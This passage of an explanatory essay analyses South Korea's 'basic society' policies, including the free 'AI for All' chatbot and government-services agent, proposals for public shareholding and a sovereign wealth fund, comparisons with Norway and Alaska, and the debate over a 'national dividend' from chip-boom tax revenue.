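The London proposal also reached Lee's government directly. In November 2025 the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a state research body, co-hosted a conference on the basic society in Ulsan. The programme lists Gough and the British researcher Anna Coote as keynote speakers on universal basic services. The institute's president, Shin Young-seok, warned that the word "basic" might make people think of a bare minimum, and said the government wanted to build better lives on top of that minimum. This aim goes further than Gough's definition and would cost more, because "better" has no upper limit.

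At the same conference the interior minister, Yun Ho-jung, said his ministry was preparing a presidential committee and a framework law. Financial News reported in February 2026 that the committee would start work on the 20th of that month with Lee as chair. Shin Jung-hoon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, had by then introduced a bill requiring the government to draw up a plan for both "basic lifetime income" and "basic services". The party wanted to pass it by the end of June. It is unclear whether the National Assembly met that deadline.

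Kim Woo-young, a lawmaker close to Lee, argued that the Assembly should pass the bill first and improve it later. That approach is reasonable for setting up a committee but poor for creating rights. The bill puts income and services side by side, and it is hard to decide which should come first when money is short. Yun said it was a misunderstanding that the state budget would cover everything, and suggested drawing on what companies spend on social responsibility. That money could pay for extras, but it can't support a guarantee because companies aren't obliged to provide it and can stop in a bad year, when people are most likely to need help.

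### AI for All

Lee has extended the idea of a basic service to AI. Under a plan called "AI for All", every resident is to get a free chatbot and an AI agent for dealing with the government. The service has not started. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao were making final checks in early December.

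The state pays for computing power and the companies run the services. 안 (2026) explains in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* that the main functions must be free and without usage limits, but companies can charge for advanced features or show advertisements. The AI agent is supposed to find public services a user qualifies for, check the conditions and apply. Korean models must account for at least half of each service, and companies may use foreign ones only for tasks that Korean models can't do well.

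The government proposed spending 250 billion won on the plan in 2027. This would rent about 2,000 advanced Nvidia processors and serve around 10 million users a day, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026). It comes to about 4,900 won a year for each resident, which hardly anyone would notice as a cash payment. The plan is a presidential pledge, so it is odd that it takes up more than 80% of the government's 2027 budget for projects with citizen participation, according to figures in *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'* (손, 2026).

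Kim Yong-beom argued for the plan in July, writing, "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce" (translated by Bahk, 2026, in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). He compared free computing to giving everyone a fishing rod, and said the state should help the market overcome barriers and then step back.

The state may find it hard to reduce its role. At a cabinet meeting in May, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that the service would be free through 2028 and that companies would then take the lead. Lee objected that people would stop using it if they had to pay, and wanted a minimum level of service to stay free permanently. By July the ministry had agreed that companies would have to keep the main functions free even after the state's computing support runs out.

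*Can free AI for everyone be sustained?*, a Korea JoongAng Daily column by an editorial writer at its sister paper, warned that this could leave the service dependent on subsidies. Each answer costs money to compute, and agents cost more than chatbots because they work through many steps. A company that has to offer unlimited free use has good reason to let the free version fall behind the paid one. A rule that the service must be good would be harder to enforce than the rule that it must be free.

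The column also predicted that people would blame the government for an agent's mistakes. In July a ministry official said that the companies would be responsible for storing and managing users' data, but this doesn't settle who pays when an agent gives wrong advice and a family loses a benefit. The National Assembly Budget Office also criticized the plan, finding that it resembles two other public AI services, one of which the interior ministry already runs with Naver and Kakao, iNews24 reported in November.

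The column suggested giving people access to AI services already on the market instead. This would still be a basic service on Gough's definition, since the state would secure access and leave production to others. It would also let people choose the best model, whether Korean or foreign. The government is now considering vouchers too, to make companies compete for users, according to Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026).

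But the plan also has an industrial purpose, which unrestricted vouchers would not serve. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (김, 2026) reports that companies and academics want the government to create early demand for Korean AI as well as fund its development. Lee also has a security argument. He told the cabinet on 1 December that public AI would keep national data in Korean hands, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). He also suggested a "data dividend" for users who share records of how they use the service. This would not be a basic income, because it would pay people for something they supply.

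A general chatbot is hard to justify as a basic service today. About half of Koreans used generative AI apps in February 2026, and nearly 23 million used ChatGPT, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026). Few of the others are likely to have suffered the serious harm that Gough has in mind. This could change quickly. Gough and the 2017 proposal both include internet access, a former luxury that became a necessity when employers and public offices began to assume everyone had it.

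The case for the public services agent is stronger, because people in trouble often fail to apply for help they are entitled to. An agent that found the right benefit and filled in the form would solve much of that problem at a tiny fraction of the cost of a basic income. But it would not help people who fail the means test, and those who struggle most with forms may also be the least likely to use an app.

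It is also hard to say how much AI is enough. A child needs only one school place, and past a certain point more food does no good, but a better AI model is still useful to someone who already has a good one. Bae told the cabinet that the free service would be almost 90% as good as some paid foreign ones. The difference could matter to a freelance translator whose competitors pay for the best, though it may not matter for a tax question. To keep the free service at that level, the state would have to keep up with companies that release better models every few months.

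Haggard (2026) argues in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* that a government can provide access to AI simply by deciding to. AI's effects on people's work, and on decisions about their jobs and loans, will matter more, and Korea has yet to build the capacity to assess them. Kim's fishing rod is also limited, because it helps people who can sell what they produce, while Lee wants a basic income because companies may soon be able to produce without them. A call-centre worker who loses a job to AI could use a free chatbot to look for work, but would still need money for rent.

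## Capital-market principles and public ownership of shares

The only hint in Hassabis's answer about how to pay for basic income or basic services is a phrase about capital markets. In the translation that ANKASAM reposted, the state would provide housing, education, transport and health care "while incorporating the principles of capital markets". The phrase could mean that private providers compete to deliver the services, that private investors finance them, or that the public owns shares in companies and gets part of its income from the returns.

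### What Hassabis may have meant

Competition between providers is already normal in Korean health care. This reading fits the "market principles" version in The Asia Business Daily and Kim Yong-beom's view of the state as an organiser of markets, reported in Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026). But Kim very probably said "capital market", and nobody would use that term for a patient's choice of hospital.

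Private finance fits Kim's sentence most closely, because it connects the capital market directly to the building of homes, schools and hospitals. For example, an insurance company could pay for a school and the state could repay it over 20 years. If the school costs 20 billion won and investors want a 5% return, the state pays about 1.6 billion won a year. If the state borrows the money itself at 3%, it pays about 1.34 billion. Private finance therefore costs about 5 billion won more over the 20 years. That is worthwhile only if the investors build more cheaply or take on a risk that the state would otherwise bear. The state sometimes keeps that risk. Korea guaranteed the revenue of the private motorway to Incheon airport, and had to pay when traffic fell well short of the forecast.

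Public ownership of shares fits the sentence less well, because shares are a way to raise money and Kim was describing how the state would provide services. The support for this reading comes from an interview Hassabis gave the same month to Harry Stebbings, a British investor and podcaster.

Stebbings asked about inequality and the concentration of wealth in a few companies. According to an automatic transcript on the site Versolexis, Hassabis suggested that pension funds should perhaps buy into all the big AI companies, "making sure that everyone has a piece of that". Alternatively, he said, every country should perhaps have a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund whose returns belong to the public) to do the same. He called this the "investment way" of sharing the gains. He then said that if AI raised productivity in only a narrow part of the economy, governments would need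 to redistribute the gains, for example by providing "infrastructure and other things".

His answer to Lee has the same two parts, things the state provides and a role for investment. Later in the interview, Hassabis used the term "capital markets" himself while explaining why Europe has no trillion-dollar technology company. He wanted pension funds to be free to put more money into growing firms, so he seems to use the term to mean investors buying stakes in companies.

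Public ownership is therefore the most likely reading, but this is an inference. No report of the briefing mentions shares or funds, and Hassabis introduced both suggestions to Stebbings with "maybe". He may have meant a mixture, in which a public fund owns shares and the returns help pay for housing and hospitals. That would fit both Kim's sentence and the interview.

### How a public stake becomes an income

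A state that wants shares can buy them with taxes or borrowed money, fund a young company in return for part of it, or accept shares as payment from people who owe tax. It can also pass a law that makes companies issue new shares to the public for free. If a company with 70 shares has to issue another 30 to a public fund, the fund owns 30% of the company and the existing shareholders' shares lose 30% of their value. This is a tax on shareholders, and investors would pay less for the next company to list in Seoul if they expected it to face the same requirement.

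Shares earn money through dividends, the part of its profit a company pays out, and through rises in their price. The fund needs a rule for how much to pay people. It could pass on only the dividends, or pay a fixed percentage of its value each year and sell some shares if the dividends fall short. If the percentage is no higher than the fund's return after inflation, the fund can keep paying indefinitely.

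Lee's 2021 pledge to give everyone 1 million won a year would cost 51 trillion won annually. To pay for it from investment returns of 4% after inflation, the state would need a fund of 1,275 trillion won (51 divided by 0.04), about half of Korea's annual output and three times its national tax revenue. The National Pension Service manages more than that, but it owes the money to pensioners. Lee's long-term goal of 500,000 won a month would require a fund of about 7,650 trillion won.

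If the state saved 50 trillion won a year for the smaller fund and reinvested all the returns, the fund would reach 1,275 trillion won in about 18 years. But 50 trillion won is almost exactly what the payment costs each year, so taxpayers would pay for a basic income for 18 years before anybody received one. After that the payment would need no taxes. A country that expects mass unemployment in 2045 might accept this, but the plan would do little for somebody who loses a job in 2028.

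Even a large public stake in one very successful company would provide only a small income per person. If a company earns 100 trillion won a year and pays out a quarter of it, a public fund with a 30% stake receives 7.5 trillion won. That is about 147,000 won per person a year, or 12,000 a month. The fund's share of the whole profit is 30 trillion won, but the company keeps three quarters of that to invest. If it invests well, its shares become more valuable, and the fund could sell some to pay people more.

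Nvidia, the American chip company that Lee likes to use as his example, pays out far less than a quarter of its profit in dividends. In its financial year to January 2026, it earned about 120 billion dollars, paid roughly 1 billion in dividends and spent about 40 billion buying back its own shares. A fund that owned 30% of Nvidia could have sold it 30% of the shares it bought back, received some 12 billion dollars and still owned 30%, because the total number of shares would have fallen in the same proportion. If the fund had been allowed to spend only dividends, Koreans would have received about 8,000 won each.

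### Lee's Korean Nvidia

Lee had proposed public shareholding more than a year before he met Hassabis. On 2 March 2025, in a YouTube discussion with AI experts, he imagined a company like Nvidia with 30% of its shares belonging to the people. With such a company, he said, Koreans "might not have to rely so much on taxes" (Asia Economy's translation). He argued that AI will raise productivity enormously, and that every citizen can share in the gain if the public sector holds part of the companies responsible. He also wanted citizens to own part of the solar and wind power that would replace imported energy, on which he said Korea spends close to 300 trillion won a year.

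The claim about taxes greatly overstated what a stake in one company could provide. In the example above, dividends of 7.5 trillion won would replace less than 2% of the 415 trillion won in national taxes that the government expected for 2026. Even the full 30 trillion won share of the profit would replace only about 7%.

*How to Make the 'Basic Society' Bet Successful* (Kim, 2025), a column in Financial News, reports that Lee's critics attacked the remark for another reason. They called it anti-business and suspected that the state would take shares in companies and then interfere in them. Kim found the remark hard to reconcile with Lee's campaign, which promised economic growth and sought centrist votes.

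Lee gave a fuller explanation on 22 May 2025, when he announced his basic society pledges and reporters asked how he would pay for them. He said large investments should involve both public and private money, and that if public funds helped a company grow, part of the profit could pay for welfare, according to Asia Economy's *"Populism" vs. "K-Nvidia Funding"... Debate Over Basic Society*. The state would get its shares by investing early in promising companies rather than by taking 30% of Samsung. The conservative People Power Party called the pledges populism, and its candidate, Kim Moon-soo, said he didn't really understand what a basic society was.

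Lee's precedent was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The government owned 48% of its shares when it began in 1987. TSMC is a good example of a state creating a successful company that private investors had been reluctant to fund, but less so of a public living on the returns, because Taiwan's government sold most of its shares over the years and now has about 6%.

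TSMC is also the success that people remember. If a state puts 1 trillion won into each of 20 young companies and 19 fail, the last one has to become 20 times as valuable for the state to recover its money. The Financial News column mentioned a Korean failure, the overseas oil and mining projects of former president Lee Myung-bak. The state invested as much as 40 trillion won in them and lost more than 20 trillion.

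### The National Growth Fund

As president, Lee has created a large investment programme, but very little of it gives the public a share. The National Growth Fund is to provide 150 trillion won over five years for AI, chips, biotechnology and other advanced industries, according to *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025) by the Financial Services Commission, Korea's financial regulator. The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reports that the fund had provided over 8 trillion won to AI companies by the end of November 2026 and will invest more than 10 trillion won in AI and related sectors in 2027.

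The original plan was for a fund of 100 trillion won. According to *새정부출범 100일, 경제회복의시동을걸다* (2025), a review of Lee's first 100 days by the accounting firm Samil PwC, half would come from private investors and half from a public fund that sells state-guaranteed bonds. Small companies would mainly get investment in return for shares, while large companies would get very cheap loans for their factories. The loans may be good industrial policy, but they do nothing for Lee's idea because they give the public no shares. If a company borrows 1 trillion won at 2% and becomes the next Nvidia, the public gets its money back with interest, and the shareholders get the gain in the company's value.

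The fund may also miss the next Nvidia. In *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026), the Financial Services Commission admits that the state development bank and the big financial groups find most of the deals, and that they look more at a company's finances than at its technology. This matters a great deal for Lee's purpose, because a stake is cheap only while a company still looks risky. The Commission plans to bring in venture capital firms to help.

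Ordinary people can invest in the same industries through a retail fund. The regulator offered it twice in 2026, with a target of 600 billion won each time. The first offering, in May, sold out within five business days. The second ran from 30 September to 15 October and raised 519.8 billion won, 86.6% of its target, according to *2차 국민참여성장펀드 완판 실패...목표액 86.6% 판매 그쳐* (안, 2026). On the last day of the sale, the Kosdaq, the Korean index of smaller companies, fell by more than 8%. Together the two offerings raised about 1.12 trillion won, less than 1% of the National Growth Fund's planned size.

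The state partly protects these investors by adding 240 billion won to the planned 1.2 trillion from the public and absorbing losses first (Jun, 2026, *State-backed AI fund draws cooler demand in second offering amid loss concerns*). If the pool of 1.44 trillion won lost 10%, the state would lose 144 billion and the public nothing. If it lost 30%, or 432 billion, the state would lose all of its 240 billion and the public would lose 192 billion, or 16% of its investment. Investors can also deduct up to 40% of their investment from their taxable income.

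The offer is generous to people who have savings. Investors must pay in a lump sum and can't withdraw it for five years, according to Asia Economy, so it doesn't suit anyone who may need the money sooner. The tax deduction is worth most to high earners. Someone who invests 10 million won and deducts 4 million saves 1.4 million won in tax at a 35% rate, but only 240,000 won at 6%. People who can't afford to invest get nothing, although their taxes help cover investors' losses.

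The regulator responded to complaints that the first offering had gone mostly to people who were already well off. For the first week of the second offering, it reserved 300 billion won for people earning up to 50 million won a year, Jun reports. Lower-income investors bought 26.5% of the total, or about 138 billion won, less than half the reserved amount. Young people had also shown relatively little interest in the first offering, according to *Why young Koreans are less interested in $420 mil. state-backed equity fund* (Lee, 2026). A bigger reservation wouldn't help people who have nothing to invest, but a fund that automatically belonged to every citizen would.

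In July 2026 the government announced a state-owned sovereign wealth fund of 20 trillion won, to start in 2027 inside the Korea Investment Corporation, which manages part of the country's foreign reserves. *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 16 trillion won will be shares in state-run banks, and about 4 trillion will be shares that the government accepted as payment of inheritance and gift taxes. The government may add excess tax revenue from the chip boom later, though it also plans a separate Future Response Fund to invest such money, according to KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026). The sovereign wealth fund needs a change in the law, which the government hoped to get through parliament by the end of 2026.

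At a 4% return, 20 trillion won would yield 800 billion won a year, or less than 16,000 won per person. The actual gain would be smaller, because the state already owns the bank shares and receives their dividends. The announced aims are to invest in strategic industries, protect national technologies and defend Korean companies against hostile takeovers, but not to make payments to citizens.

The 4 trillion won of tax shares probably includes a stake much like the one Lee imagined. In 2023 the family of the late founder of Nexon, a Korean games company, paid its inheritance tax with almost 30% of the group's holding company, then valued at 4.7 trillion won. The government put the stake up for auction that December and received no bids. Most Koreans never noticed that they had come to own part of a successful technology group, because public ownership makes no tangible difference to households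 without a payout rule.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway has the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. The government pays its oil and gas revenue into the fund, which invests only abroad, with about 70% in shares. It was worth about 21.3 trillion kroner at the end of 2025, or some 3.8 million kroner (well over 300,000 dollars) for each Norwegian. The fund makes no direct payments to citizens. Under a 2001 rule, the government may spend the fund's expected return after inflation, now set at 3% a year, through the ordinary budget. This pays for roughly a quarter of public spending, including hospitals, schools and pensions.

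If Hassabis meant that public investment should pay for public services, Norway is the closest example. Its sovereign wealth fund also does what he recommended to Stebbings, since Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet are among its largest holdings. Even Norwegians without savings therefore share in the gains from the AI boom.

Alaska pays its residents directly from its Permanent Fund, which began in 1976 with part of the state's oil revenue and is now worth more than 80 billion dollars. Since 1982, nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children, has received a yearly dividend. A family of four received 4,000 dollars in 2025. The payment is in cash, individual and unconditional, so it is closer to a basic income than anything Korea has tried, although it comes only once a year.

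| Fund | Source of the money | What it owns | What people receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oil and gas revenue | Foreign shares, bonds and property | Public services, from about 3% of the fund a year |
| Alaska | Oil revenue | Shares, bonds and property in many countries | A yearly payment to each resident, and state services |
| Korea's retail fund | Investors' savings and 240 billion won from the state | Mainly Korean companies in advanced industries | Returns for those who bought in |
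| Korea's planned sovereign wealth fund | State-bank shares and shares paid as tax | Those shares and stakes in strategic industries | No payment announced |

Alaska's dividend has lasted long enough to show how a permanent payment affects work. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other American states whose job markets had closely resembled Alaska's before the dividend began in 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with a job. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%.

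In the OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois, by contrast, recipients worked slightly less. The payments there were much larger per adult, which may fully explain the difference. Jones and Marinescu suggest another explanation. When everyone in a state receives money, they spend it in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more people, and this can make up for those who choose to work less. Employment did hold up better in local services than in industries that sell to the rest of the country, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

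The result is encouraging for a small basic income, but Korea could not count on the same boost to local jobs. Alaska's dividend comes from oil and from investments around the world, so it adds to local spending, whereas Korean taxpayers would first have to spend less to build a fund. The result also comes from a single state with an unusual economy, where oil prices could have affected employment at the same time.

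Alaska shows how easily politicians can change a payout rule. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend because low oil prices had caused a budget shortfall. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend has to compete with other spending for approval. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022, including a special payment for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025. Most of the money the state takes from the fund each year now goes to public services. Alaskans argue every year about how to divide the money between cash payments and schools, a choice that Hassabis's answer left open.

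### Objections to a public fund

Norway and Alaska started their funds with oil money, which Korea doesn't have. If Korea uses taxes to buy shares at the market price, the country as a whole is no richer, because the sellers receive what the public pays. The benefit is that everyone owns an equal part of shares that mostly wealthy people owned before. That is a good reason to have a fund if the concern is inequality, but the taxes will be as unpopular as any others.

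Borrowing to buy shares avoids the tax but adds risk. A state that borrows 100 trillion won at 3% and earns 6% makes 3 trillion won a year. If the shares then fall by 30%, it loses ten years of gains. The government already ran a deficit of 104 trillion won in 2024, by its main budget measure, so it has little room to take that risk. The cheapest sources for a fund are temporary windfalls, because it can turn one good year into a small permanent income, and shares that people hand over as tax.

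Share prices also move a lot. The Kosdaq fell by about 30% between 22 May and 14 September 2026, from 1,161 to 807. If the fund of 1,275 trillion won fell by that much and paid out 4% of its current value, the yearly payment would drop from 1 million won to 700,000. If it paid 4% of its average value over five years, the payment would drop only to 940,000 in the first year. Averaging works well for a short crash, but the payment would still have to fall after a long slump. Norway's fund lost 14% in 2022, but the government could keep funding services such as schools because it treats spending 3% of the fund a year as an average and can spend more in a bad year.

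The charge that Lee's idea is anti-business is strongest when the state would own a large share of a single company. With a 30% stake, the state would often be the biggest shareholder, and a minister could press the company to keep open a factory in a marginal constituency. Korea has some experience of political interference in public shareholdings. In 2015 the National Pension Service voted for a merger of two Samsung companies that strengthened the founding family's control, and courts later convicted a former health minister of pressing the fund to support it.

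Officials say the planned sovereign wealth fund will avoid such pressure, because a government committee will set only broad directions and the corporation's board will approve each investment. But they also want the fund to use its votes and protect companies from takeovers, so it can hardly stay out of business decisions. Norway's approach is safer because its fund may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company, and it owns about 1.5% of the average one. Small stakes in thousands of companies can earn as much as large stakes in a few, with much less temptation to interfere. Lee would have to give up the 30% to follow this approach, but he doesn't need it to provide a public income.

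The biggest AI companies are also foreign. Korea can't require Alphabet to give it shares, and it is too late to invest in Alphabet as a start-up. It can still buy Alphabet shares at the market price, as Hassabis suggested to Stebbings. The National Pension Service already does so, which gives Korean pensioners a share of the gains from the AI boom but leaves out people who have never paid in. The planned sovereign wealth fund would invest at home instead. That may help Korean industry, but it is a poor way to secure an income, because Korean wages and tax revenue already depend heavily on the country's chipmakers. If chip sales collapsed, employment, tax revenue and the value of the fund would all fall together.

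Foreign AI shares could work more like insurance. If AI replaces Korean office workers faster than expected, the companies that sell it should earn more, and a fund that owns their shares would have more to pay out just when people need it. But the insurance is incomplete, because share prices already include the profits that investors expect, so a fund that buys today gains only if AI companies do better than that. Competition could also force those companies to sell AI cheaply. Their customers would then keep most of the gain, and the fund might earn little even as Korean office workers lose their jobs.

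## Who has a claim to the profits of AI

On 12 May 2026, fifteen days after briefing reporters on the meeting with Hassabis, Kim Yong-beom proposed returning part of the profits of the AI boom to all Koreans under the provisional name "national dividend". Companies pay dividends to shareholders, but many Koreans own no shares in Samsung Electronics or SK hynix, so Kim needed a reason why they should have a claim on chip profits. Hassabis's remark about robots suggests that workers could have a separate claim, based on what they lose or contribute when a company automates.

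### The national dividend

Kim made his case in a Facebook post, summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026). He first argued that chip profits are structural, meaning they will outlast the usual upturn. Companies first bought memory chips to train AI models. They now also need them to run the models, and will need more for AI agents and robots. Kim expects each new use to require more memory than the last and to add to earlier demand. He also thinks Korea is hard to replace as a supplier, because the United States designs chips but manufactures few, and other countries don't trust China. If he is right, Korea could earn excess profits for many years.

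The industry's history gives reason for doubt. In 2023 SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, and Samsung's chip division lost almost twice as much. When memory is scarce, prices rise and every producer builds new factories. The factories open at about the same time a few years later, and prices collapse.

Kim's point about layers of demand doesn't fully answer this, because profits depend on demand growing faster than supply, and the government is helping to increase supply. The economic strategy published by KDI includes 800 trillion won of investment in chips, with four new factories in the south-west. But those factories will take years to build, and three companies make most of the world's memory, so high profits could easily last until 2028. They are much less certain in the 2030s, when Hassabis expects AGI and people may need the money most.

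Kim's next premise was that the profits come from an industrial base that the whole population built over half a century. Much of this is true. Taxpayers funded the engineers' schooling and the power grid. In the late 1980s a state research institute led the project in which Samsung and its rivals developed a new generation of memory chips. The state still gives chipmakers large tax credits for building factories.

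But companies already pay for these foundations through tax. The Bank of Korea's estimates of who gains from the boom entered the debate in November, and ETNews's *'반도체 호황' 삼전닉스 덕에 '더 걷힌 세금'* (2026) gives the figures as the ruling party's leader cited them. Of 576 trillion won in additional value this year, companies would receive 328 trillion, the government 177 trillion and households 41 trillion, which leaves 30 trillion unaccounted for. By these estimates, the state is already collecting almost a third of the gain.

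Chipmakers' reliance on shared foundations such as schools and roads can justify taxing them, but it doesn't show whether the public's fair share of their profits is a third or a half. Korean shipbuilders and cosmetics companies rely on those foundations too, so the argument supports a tax on all profits better than a special tax on one industry.

Kim concluded from these two premises that part of the profits should return to everyone. He warned that the gains from AI would otherwise go mainly to shareholders, key engineers and people who own property around Seoul. Much of the middle class might get little more than cheaper imports from a stronger won.

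Even people who work with the president objected to the conclusion. Lee Byung-tae, an emeritus professor of management and vice-chair of the president's committee on regulation, said the dividend came from a feudal view of companies and violated shareholders' rights, according to Newspim's *이병태 "국민배당은 봉건적 기업관 산물…시장·주주권 침해"* (2026). Shareholders have a reasonable complaint if the state takes part of their profits in good years but leaves them all the losses in years like 2023.

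Such a rule could also discourage investment. Suppose a new chip factory has an even chance of earning 30 trillion won over its life or losing 22 trillion. On average it makes 4 trillion, so it is worth building. If the state takes an extra 8 trillion when the factory succeeds and gives nothing back when it fails, the average falls to zero and the company may not build it. The state could avoid much of this by letting companies deduct past losses and by taxing only profits above a generous normal return. But officials would then have to decide what a normal return is for a business whose profits vary so much.

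Kim also left open what "returning" the money would mean. He mentioned start-up capital for young people, a basic income for rural and fishing communities, support for artists, higher pensions and retraining accounts, each of which would go to a particular group. If everyone has a claim because everyone built the industrial base, an equal payment to each citizen follows more naturally than a grant to artists. Kim's list makes more sense as a way to help people the boom has missed, which is a good aim but does not depend on who built the industrial base.

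### A levy, tax revenue or a voluntary payment

The objections about investment and shareholders apply only if the state takes more from companies than it does now. Whether Kim wanted that depends on where the money for the dividend would come from. There are three main possibilities.

Suppose a chipmaker makes a profit of 100 trillion won in a year when the government expected 60 trillion and a normal profit would be 40 trillion. With a 25% profit tax, the state collects 25 trillion instead of the budgeted 15 trillion. The extra 10 trillion is excess tax revenue, which the government can spend without changing the company's tax bill. A levy on excess profits would be a new tax. At 20% of profit above 40 trillion, it would take another 12 trillion. A voluntary contribution would be whatever the company agreed to give.

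| Source of the dividend | Extra cost to the company | What the state could pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Excess tax revenue | None | 10 trillion won, only in years when revenue beats the budget |
| Levy on excess profits | 12 trillion won | 12 trillion won, only in years of high profits |
| Voluntary contribution | The company decides | Unpredictable |

The company in the example keeps 75 trillion won after tax, and the levy would reduce that by 16%. If shareholders expected the same levy every year, they would immediately pay about 16% less for the shares. But a plan to spend taxes the company has already paid should hardly affect the price.

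Kim almost certainly meant excess tax revenue. He admitted in his post that without it, the national dividend would be "a hollow idea", which would make no sense if he had planned a new levy. He didn't propose a tax rate or ask companies to donate. iNews24 reported that at a debate with journalists on 24 June, he again called for a public discussion of how to use excess tax revenue and said that the country had to balance investment, saving and welfare.

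But the wording of Kim's post could easily have led a shareholder to conclude that the government wanted a share of Samsung's earnings. The post repeatedly referred to returning "excess profits", which belong to companies, and compared Korea's choice with Norway's use of its oil wealth. In early December, a Segye Ilbo editorial was still recalling the trouble that Kim, by then no longer policy chief, had caused with the idea six months earlier.

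Voluntary contributions would avoid the legal and political problems, but they rarely raise much. In 2017 Korea set up a fund for companies that had gained from free-trade agreements to help farming and fishing communities. It was meant to raise 100 billion won a year, but companies gave well under half of that. Chipmakers' managers would also struggle to justify a large gift to Korean citizens because they answer to shareholders, roughly half of whom are foreign at Samsung and SK hynix.

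### The Economist interview and the Dalian remarks

President Lee went further than Kim in the interview The Economist published on 10 June. He spoke of returning part of the excess profits themselves, not only tax revenue, through a new mechanism such as basic income. Financial News understood him to mean that it was too early to act but that the country needed to think about the question in the long term.

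The presidential office quickly played the interview down. Pressian reported that the office said Lee had not been referring to any particular company or issue. The office said he was describing a task that countries might one day face if they want the capitalist market order to survive the change to AI. Its response denied that a levy on Samsung was coming but kept the principle.

Lee had been more cautious at his press conference two days before the interview came out, though he said even then that he could not ignore the question. The two statements are compatible, since someone can believe that AI profits will have to support a basic income in the 2030s and also that debating it now would frighten investors. But Lee didn't specify a condition for deciding that the time had come, such as a level of unemployment or a fall in labour's share of national income, so he can put off the decision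 indefinitely without breaking his promise.

On 24 June Lee's prime minister at the time, Kim Min-seok, came closest to promising action. At a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, the moderator asked him about the social gaps that AI might cause. Kim said Korean chipmakers' huge profits had raised the question of how to distribute them. He said there was no clear answer yet, but that combining AI wealth with basic income was "one idea we are considering". According to Financial News, he also thought Korea had a responsibility to run experiments linking the two and to share the advantages and disadvantages with other countries.

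Tying a basic income to chip revenue would be a valuable experiment because most trials test only what recipients do with the money. It would also show whether people can plan around a payment that rises and falls, and whether voters accept a cut when the boom ends. The rural basic income can't show this because it pays a fixed amount.

Kim Yong-beom gave a different answer in Seoul on the same day. According to Newspim's *김용범 "초과세수로 담대한 청년 프로그램 만들 것"* (2026), he described a record boom alongside an "extreme employment cliff" and promised a bold programme for young people in the next budget, funded by the additional tax revenue. A day later, Edaily reported a proposal much closer to a true dividend, under which the state would invest excess tax revenue in a wealth fund and pay the returns to citizens. The government chose something closer to Kim's youth programme.

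### The Future Response Fund

On 5 July the government and the ruling party discussed a new fund to invest the tax windfall from the chip boom (Yi, 2026, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*). Lee announced the fund eight days later, saying it would invest in future industries and in policies for younger generations (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue*). In August the planned size was at least 100 trillion won (Jun, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). It had grown to 201.5 trillion won by the time the National Assembly approved the fund on 2 December.

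The growth came from tax receipts that repeatedly exceeded forecasts. By September the government expected to collect more than 465 trillion won in 2026, about 50 trillion above its spring estimate and above the previous record of 395.9 trillion in 2022, as 이 (2026) reported in *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?*.

Most of the fund's money is "windfall revenue", which is tax revenue above the long-term trend. The budget ministry distinguishes this from excess revenue, which is revenue above the government's forecast, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). Suppose the trend of the past ten years points to 300 trillion won, the government forecasts 450 trillion because of the boom, and companies and households pay 470 trillion. The windfall in the forecast is 150 trillion and the excess is 20 trillion. The government's original plan relied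 on 158.5 trillion won of windfall revenue in 2027, and the final version adds 39.2 trillion of excess revenue from 2026.

Under this rule, if high chip profits last, they will gradually raise the ten-year trend, and the windfall will shrink even though the state is still collecting the money. The fund therefore suits a temporary boom better than the permanent change Kim described. If the change is permanent, the tax revenue would go into the ordinary budget, where a dividend would have to compete with defence and pensions.

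The fund has four spending accounts and keeps most of the remaining money as a reserve. The final figures come from 임 (2026), *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*.

| Part of the fund | Amount for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Growth industries | 13.7 trillion won |
| Regions | 9.8 trillion won |
| Education and talent | 9.0 trillion won |
| Young people | 6.4 trillion won |
| Reserve | 129.2 trillion won |

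None of these accounts pays every citizen. The government's first version included a child allowance and grants for births and marriages, but the Assembly moved these and eight other programmes, worth 6.9 trillion won in all, to the ordinary budget and other funds. Families will still get the payments, but not from the fund set up to share the gains from the chip boom.

Moving the allowances was sensible because a child allowance has to continue every year, and the National Assembly Budget Office expects above-trend revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. The change also makes the fund look less like a national dividend and more like an investment budget. Someone with no children, no job in a growth industry and no plans to study may notice no benefit from it.

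The reserve could pay a small dividend. If the government kept 129.2 trillion won invested and distributed 4% a year, each of Korea's 51 million people would receive about 100,000 won annually. The government plans instead to save the money for future investment and for years when tax revenue falls.

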